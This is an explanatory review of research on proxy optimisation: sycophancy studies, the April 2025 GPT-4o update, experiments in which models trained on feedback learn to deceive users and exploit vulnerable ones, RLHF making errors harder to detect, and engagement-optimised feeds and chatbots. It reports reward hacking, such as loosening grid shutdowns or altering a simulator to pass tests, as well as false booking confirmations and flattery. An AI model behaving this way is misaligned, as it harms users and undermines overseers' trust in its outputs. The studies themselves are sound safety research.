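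Whether a higher score means a worse result also depends on the optimiser's capability. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a fixed proxy that scores outcomes but not the actions that lead to them. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which is no higher than what a policy could achieve without knowing anything about its environment or its designers' wishes. In one of their examples, an AI system writes software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. A weak system does little damage, but a very capable one could reduce the outage count by loosening the settings that trigger protective shutdowns, and pass the tests by altering the simulator. This would create a serious risk of a blackout.

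Marklund and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a proxy that is safe for a sufficiently capable optimiser must contain an enormous amount of information about what people want. Any particular good outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify a great many alternatives. Their strongest assumption is that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. They relax it by allowing groups of similar outcomes to share the same value, and argue that supplying enough information would usually still be impractical. If people's preferences follow simpler patterns than this, a safe proxy may need much less information.

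The same model also supports moderate optimisation. However little information designers can provide, some proxy at some level of pressure does better than the best uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies may differ in how well they turn out. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". Neither the law nor the score identifies the right level of pressure, since the score rises both before and after value peaks. To find the peak, the support company would need separate evidence about value, for example by asking a sample of customers a month later whether their refund arrived.

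## Does training on human approval teach models to flatter and mislead?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users instead of giving them truthful answers or good advice. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic showed that it was widespread in the AI assistants of the time. Many researchers later named training on human approval as the main cause, because raters often prefer sycophantic answers, but they rarely compared models before and after that training.

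### How sycophantic are current models?

Recent models do well on tests like those of Sharma and colleagues, in which a user states something false or objects to a correct answer. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran such tests on four models, with 30 responses for each combination of model, test and prompting method. It found no sycophancy in 22 of the 24 combinations.

Models do worse when users ask about their own conduct and there is no fact to check. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) use the term social sycophancy for affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image. They gave 11 models about 3,000 requests for personal advice and looked at the replies that clearly endorsed or criticised what the user had done. Human advisers endorsed the user in 39% of such replies, and the models did so 47 percentage points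 more often on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

*Narration-of-Thought* found a similar contrast within one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored almost zero on the factual tests but accepted the poster's framing in 5 of 10 posts from the same forum. Ten posts are too few to give a reliable rate.

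*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Each model received 60 standard messages in which a user described a decision and said which way they were leaning. Every model, on average, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this tendency has not significantly increased or decreased since 2024.

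Sycophancy has varied from one model to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's Gemini models became more sycophantic in generation 2.5 and returned to roughly their earlier level in generation 3.0, though the differences were small. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its targeted tests found sycophancy in 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies and less than 6% of GPT-5's, according to *Egy korszak véget ér* in the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus.

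The rate also depends on the subject. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It reported sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

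### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI reply that either supported them or did not. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to be about as sycophantic as commercial models or to avoid sycophancy.

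In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. But after live conversations with the sycophantic model, they rated themselves as more in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to repair the conflict. The effects were larger for people who only read a reply.

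The study, published in *Science* in March 2026, had 2,405 participants (Lee, 2026, *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, in Korean). On one exploratory measure, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault when there was no sycophancy, compared with 50% when there was.

A rater or user who prefers such answers can therefore reward advice that leaves them worse off. But the preference may have a limit. In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary one or one told to be more sycophantic. About 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% of the more sycophantic one's.

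People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less keen to use it again. The two studies may be compatible, because Cheng and colleagues compared a typical amount of sycophancy with less, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical amount with more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level of validation that people like best. People may also want more support after a quarrel with a friend than when they are choosing an investment.

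The ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that it would push people further in the direction they were leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the chatbot's arguments and allowed for its flattery. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on the gap compared with no chatbot, so the extra sycophancy cancelled most of the benefit.

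### Which stage of training makes models sycophantic?

Raters' preferences show that training on approval could increase sycophancy, but they don't show how much sycophancy comes from this training. To find out, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three families of open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers had published a copy of the model after each training stage. They ran three tests on every copy. The table gives the average sycophancy rate across the three families.

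| Test | After general text | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Affirms the user in personal matters | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest late increases came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded automatically checkable answers. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 82% of the time before that stage and 94% after it.

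Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, and checked that strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour. They then measured how strongly each dataset activated the pattern. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers, and there was far more of this data than preference data. A high score suggests that a dataset encourages sycophancy, but Yang and colleagues stress that it is not proof.

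These results count against the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models. They are weaker evidence that human approval plays little part. SmolLM3 already agreed with users' opinions 92% of the time before preference training, which left little room for an increase. Developers also often use existing models to write example answers for training, and those models may have become sycophantic through earlier training on approval. None of the three model families was trained with a reward taken directly from users' reactions, like the one OpenAI added to GPT-4o in 2025.

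### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards at once, some for correctness or safety and others for whether users like the reply. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The update also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and added more recent data.

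OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

A modest change in the weights given to two rewards can make training start to favour flattery. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward 20%, the honest reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

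Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

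The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a release, even when A/B tests look good.

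The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on much the same evidence. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, users' preferences between replies, and usage patterns. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will tend to do well on such a test for the same reason it did well in training.

A later *New York Times* investigation found that user retention had also influenced the choice. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure within the company. Engineers had made many versions of the update and tested the best few on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, called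 HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users excessively, but OpenAI released it.

As far as this reporting shows, OpenAI used return rates to choose between finished versions, not as a reward in training. Training on thumbs-up reactions made flattering replies more likely, and picking the version that brought the most people back then added to the selection for flattery.

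In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help if people come to dislike flattery, as many did within days of the launch. But HH had also done well on daily returns, so measuring whether people come back might not have exposed the problem.

Restoring the earlier version did not end the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also one that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. The company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it. In August OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked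 to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The episode is good evidence that training on user feedback can cause sycophancy in a commercial product, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It has not published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward, which would show how much that reward contributed.

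### Training a model on simulated users

Researchers can isolate the effect of user feedback by training a model on nothing else. Doing so with real people could harm them, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with users played by another language model, which also rated the conversations. The researchers labelled the highest-rated conversations as good and the lowest-rated as bad, and trained the model on these labels with KTO, the method for learning from single reactions. The updated model was then used in the next round.

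They built four settings in which harmful or dishonest replies could earn good ratings.

| Setting | What led to good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
| Help with bookings | No mention that the booking system had failed | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
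| Advice on a risky action | The user's good experience after taking the action | To play down the harm, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

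In the booking setting, the user could not see the error message, so the model got good feedback immediately when it falsely confirmed a booking. It also learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by assuming that most users would reward good advice. Only users described as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the descriptions did not directly call these users gullible, as long as some other detail set them apart.

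The good feedback from the other 98% did not prevent this, because the model could tell the two groups apart and got the highest reward by treating them differently. If it had been unable to distinguish them, encouraging harm would have lost it far more good ratings than it gained. The difference in treatment also makes the harm hard to find. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would see about two with vulnerable users, and a test that used none of the relevant cues might not reveal the harm at all.

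Standard tests largely missed the problem. Training on user feedback often had no effect on the models' sycophancy and toxicity scores. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training.

One of the two kinds of safeguard the researchers tried was mixing examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. It improved the models' scores on the standard tests, however, so a developer who relied on those scores might wrongly conclude that the safeguard had worked.

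For the other safeguard, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to identify harmful conversations and removed them from the training data. They tried several versions, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the harmful conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, and the filter often failed to flag this as manipulation. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases the filter let through.

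Williams and colleagues also let some trained models write out their reasoning before replying. When the models encouraged a harmful act, they almost always justified it as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. This written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the reply, so it is weak evidence that the models intended to manipulate anyone.

The main limitation is that the researchers decided which replies the simulated users would reward. The experiments show that a model can learn to find and exploit such users, but not how many real people would give this kind of feedback. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one setting was unrealistic because users who took a harmful action always had a good experience in the short term. The result for the 2% makes this limitation less serious, since it shows that the problem requires only a small group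 of people who reward bad advice and whom the model can identify from their messages.

### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Flattery may work less well on paid annotators, but they can still make mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained on a stand-in for human judgement becomes better at hiding its errors from real people. Sharma and colleagues had explicitly instructed a model to deceive people when they studied whether it could mislead them, but Wen and colleagues gave no such instruction.

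The researchers used two tasks. In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters read passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about each passage, and argued for its choice. They trained it separately with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, another model wrote code, and its reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

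The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each question. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
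| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, although the models were hardly more accurate. The false positive rate (last column), which is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming.

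Training changed how the models presented wrong answers. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more likely to pass the simple tests people write. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the full set.

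Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors more convincing.

### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, wanted to build on this work. Carroll had also worked on the experiments with simulated users. At first the team reproduced the pattern in the reading task: reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that their trained models gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

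They found two problems in the original code. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it had no way to check whether an argument was true. The model in training did receive the passage, but the code cut it off after 482 tokens. GPT-4o, which the team used as a check, judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward model could reward it only for sounding right.

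Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, because it could handle longer texts, and let it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed at around 50%, no better than guessing.

To separate these changes, Chandna and colleagues ran the new model with the original restrictions on what each model could see. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounted for most of the improvement. But even with these restrictions, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. This conflicts with their own summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The choice of model or the written reasoning must also have mattered, and they did not test these separately.

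The original team stood by their conclusions. They replied that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article. They also argued that the difference between intended and unintended deception is a matter of degree, and that it is useful to learn how details such as shortened texts affect it.

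The reply is only partly convincing. Someone in a hurry who has the passage can still look up a quotation, as the people in the study could, while the reward model had no passage to check. The paper also presented its method as standard practice without mentioning either restriction. But graders often lack the information they need. For instance, raters who see only a support assistant's transcripts are in much the same position as the reward model. The original experiment is therefore better evidence about training with badly informed graders than about RLHF in general.

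The replication also has limits. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments, with few runs because each took eight powerful processors about three days. They did not ask people to judge the new model's answers, so nobody knows whether its remaining errors had become more convincing, which can happen even when a model becomes more accurate.

Chandna and colleagues also did not rerun the other reading experiment, which produced the 24.1-point rise, though its reward model had the same problem. Their criticism applies less to the programming result, because its reward came from running the code. The original software cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect.

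### Why users and annotators may pose different risks

A model trained on users' reactions can adapt to the person who will rate it. Because it sees what they write and may remember earlier conversations, it can learn which people respond well to flattery or false reassurance. A model trained on annotators' ratings usually knows nothing about the individual annotator. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then exploit only weaknesses that annotators share, such as a liking for confident answers. The difference is smaller when annotators chat with the model themselves, because their messages also reveal something about them.

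Users also have a personal stake in the answer. Someone who describes a quarrel may want to hear that they were right, while an annotator reading the same conversation has less reason to care. Annotators may never find out whether the advice worked, but their employer can give them instructions, more time and relevant documents. For example, a company could show its annotators the payment records so that they would mark down a false promise that had pleased the customer.

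These differences suggest that user feedback is riskier than annotators' judgements, and Chandna and colleagues draw the same distinction. They accept that training on user feedback has already led a commercial model to mislead people, but doubt that the reading experiment shows much about ordinary training on annotators' judgements. None of these experiments trained the same model on both kinds of feedback, so it is still unclear how large the difference is. The advantage of using annotators also depends on what their employers let them see.

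## What happens when systems are trained for clicks, sales, votes or profit?

Clicks, sales, votes and profit come from what people do, so a system can train on them without a rater. But they show whether people are better off only if people who lose out behave differently from people who gain.

### Social media feeds

Social media companies usually rank posts by how likely each user is to respond to them. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

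In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people also wanted the tweets that the ranking gave them. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

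| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

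Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The differences were modest in absolute terms. About 8.5% of tweets in the chronological feed expressed hostility towards the other side, and ranking added about 3 percentage points. On a scale from −1 (unwanted) to 1 (wanted), political tweets averaged 0.52 in the chronological feed and 0.47 in the ranked feed.

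Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the reader's opponents. They largely avoided this problem by favouring the less hostile tweet when two were equally wanted. A real platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets, so its results might differ.

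Replies may explain part of the gap between what people engage with and what they value. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and measured which values the posts in their feeds expressed. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that X's algorithm promoted were negatively correlated with their own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans.

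People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, replies would make up about two thirds of the total if every other kind of engagement counted once. An angry reply could therefore lead X to show the user more posts like the one that provoked it. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

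Other studies of the same platform found mixed effects. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) found that the ranked feed contained less news than the chronological one, but that this news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. A seven-week experiment on X, summarised in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), randomly assigned users to either feed. Switching users from the chronological to the ranked feed increased engagement and shifted their political opinions towards conservative positions, but did not change hostility between the parties. Switching them the other way had no comparable effect, partly because they kept following the activist accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

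The lasting harm to users is therefore uncertain. Twitter benefited from the extra time people spent on it, but it showed them political tweets they liked less. Twitter could not have detected this loss from time spent, because a reader who stops to argue with an unwelcome tweet also spends longer on the platform.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook tried to choose a better measure than time spent. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, for the sake of users' well-being. He expected this to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation based on internal documents, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), found a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017,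 and the company feared that people might eventually leave.

Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" with points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how the people involved knew each other. Before multipliers, a post with 100 likes earned 100 points, while one with 10 likes and 10 significant comments earned 310. The point values were the same whether friends were comforting each other or strangers were arguing.

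The change worked by the company's measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. Facebook's researchers concluded the heavy weight on reshares and comments had made angry posts more prominent.

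Publishers and politicians also changed what they posted. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while news videos and articles about self-care and animals struggled. He said staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. A comparison of two feeds at one moment, like the one Milli and colleagues made, doesn't capture this effect, because posts written to spread under the algorithm appear in the chronological feed too.

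The people who gave these accounts had a stake in the matter, since the change also reduced publishers' traffic. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Still, its own data scientists took the complaints seriously enough to propose fixes.

One proposal was to stop boosting posts that the algorithm predicted would get comments and shares further along a chain of reshares. Early tests on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a drop in Facebook's count of meaningful social interactions. The point system included angry arguments in that count, so removing them would lower it.

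### Chatbots that keep people talking

Developers can also train chatbots on engagement. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, did this for Chai, an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. They assumed that a user who continues a conversation found the last reply engaging, so they trained a reward model on past chats to predict whether the user would continue. For each message, the chatbot generated four possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

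The researchers compared the chatbot on its own with the chatbot assisted by each of three reward models for 30 days. The first model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen.

| Reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
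|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users were active on day 30 without a reward model, the best version would have raised this to about 13%. Selecting for continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest rise in retention, so conversation length was a poor guide even to what the company wanted. Users presumably got something they liked, since they returned by choice. But the researchers measured only use and ratings of single replies, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone slept less or saw their friends less.

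Meta had a similar aim for its AI characters. Nie and colleagues asked annotators which reply was more engaging and tested each new version on users for a week. They measured breadth, the average share of days on which people used the characters, and depth, the amount of use among those who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on their predecessors, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

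The exception, version 12, is a commercial example of overoptimisation. A reward model trained on user conversations rated version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth hardly changed. The team caught the problem because it could measure engagement, its final aim, directly. It now treats win rates above 65% as a warning.

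Harm to users is harder to catch. Meta monitored its models' replies for problems such as needless refusals, preachiness and excess emojis. These checks cover the quality of a reply, not its effect on the user's life. A person who becomes dependent on a character and chats for hours each day raises the depth figure.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 others for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) likewise found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. Neither finding proves that chatbots cause the harm, because lonely or distressed people may use them more.

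Another concern is what kind of content keeps people talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of people whose conversations with chatbots had fed delusions. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also lasted longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. If the same pattern holds for users in general, training on conversation length would make chatbots send such messages more often, even though no developer had chosen to reward them.

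Retention would probably not show serious harm to a small group. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 10,000 users would include about seven such people. If all seven stopped using the chatbot, retention would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If they used it more, the figures would improve.

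### Moloch's Bargain: training for sales, votes and engagement

Feeds and companion apps involve real users, so researchers outside the companies can rarely control the training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated audiences to study whether training language models for market success makes them less honest. The title refers to an essay in which Moloch, an ancient god associated with sacrifice, stands for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

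They trained two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. In the sales task, a model wrote a pitch from a real description of an electronics product on Amazon. In the election task, it wrote a campaign statement from a candidate's biography. In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing, and the models were instructed to stay truthful.

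For each training item, the model wrote two messages after reasoning about them. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, then played 20 people with different personalities. Each read both messages, gave their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou used these responses in two ways:

- Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it.
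- Text feedback added a second exercise, in which the model also learned to predict what each member of the audience had thought about the two messages.

For each test item, the audience then chose between a message from the trained model and one from its untrained version. The table shows how often the audience chose the trained model's message, where 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
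|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

El and Zou used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check each message against its source for harmful content, and had people validate these checks. The next table shows the share of messages with each problem.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
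|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
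| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts, or about 3 more posts in every 100. Llama's rate fell by 28.9% with the same training method, although its posts also became more popular. All the other rates in the table rose.

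Some of the false claims were small. A sales pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing in Pakistan gave the death toll as 80, when the article said at least 78. In the election task, the model described a candidate as a "defender of our Constitution" before training and as an opponent of the "radical progressive left's assault" on it after training.

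Most of the increases are too small to be convincing individually. If El and Zou checked one message per test item, Qwen's rise in misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43% means about 15 misleading pitches instead of 9, a difference that could often arise by chance. Qwen's rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. El and Zou repeated the automatic checks three times and got similar results, but this only tests whether the checker is consistent, not whether another training run would produce the same models. Nearly all the rates rose, which is better evidence than any single increase, although the results are not independent.

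The paper's opening summary also makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained by rejection fine-tuning and the second from Llama trained by text feedback. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. Qwen's pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales.

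The two trained versions of Llama improved on sales, and El and Zou tested one of them, the text-feedback version, on people. Participants compared its pitches with the untrained model's and said which would make them more likely to buy the product. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated audience's rate of 55.9%. A difference this large from an even split is very unlikely to be chance. The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over to people, but participants did not spend their own money or find out later whether a product matched its pitch. El and Zou did not run a test with people for elections or social media.

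The simulated audience saw only the messages, not the product descriptions, biographies or articles behind them, so an invented detail could make a message more attractive but could not count against it. In a real market, some buyers return goods or leave angry reviews, and rivals and journalists expose false claims. The experiment also counted a "sale" when one pitch was chosen over another, without recording whether anyone would have bought nothing. Both messages came from the same model, so the training did not include a rival company.

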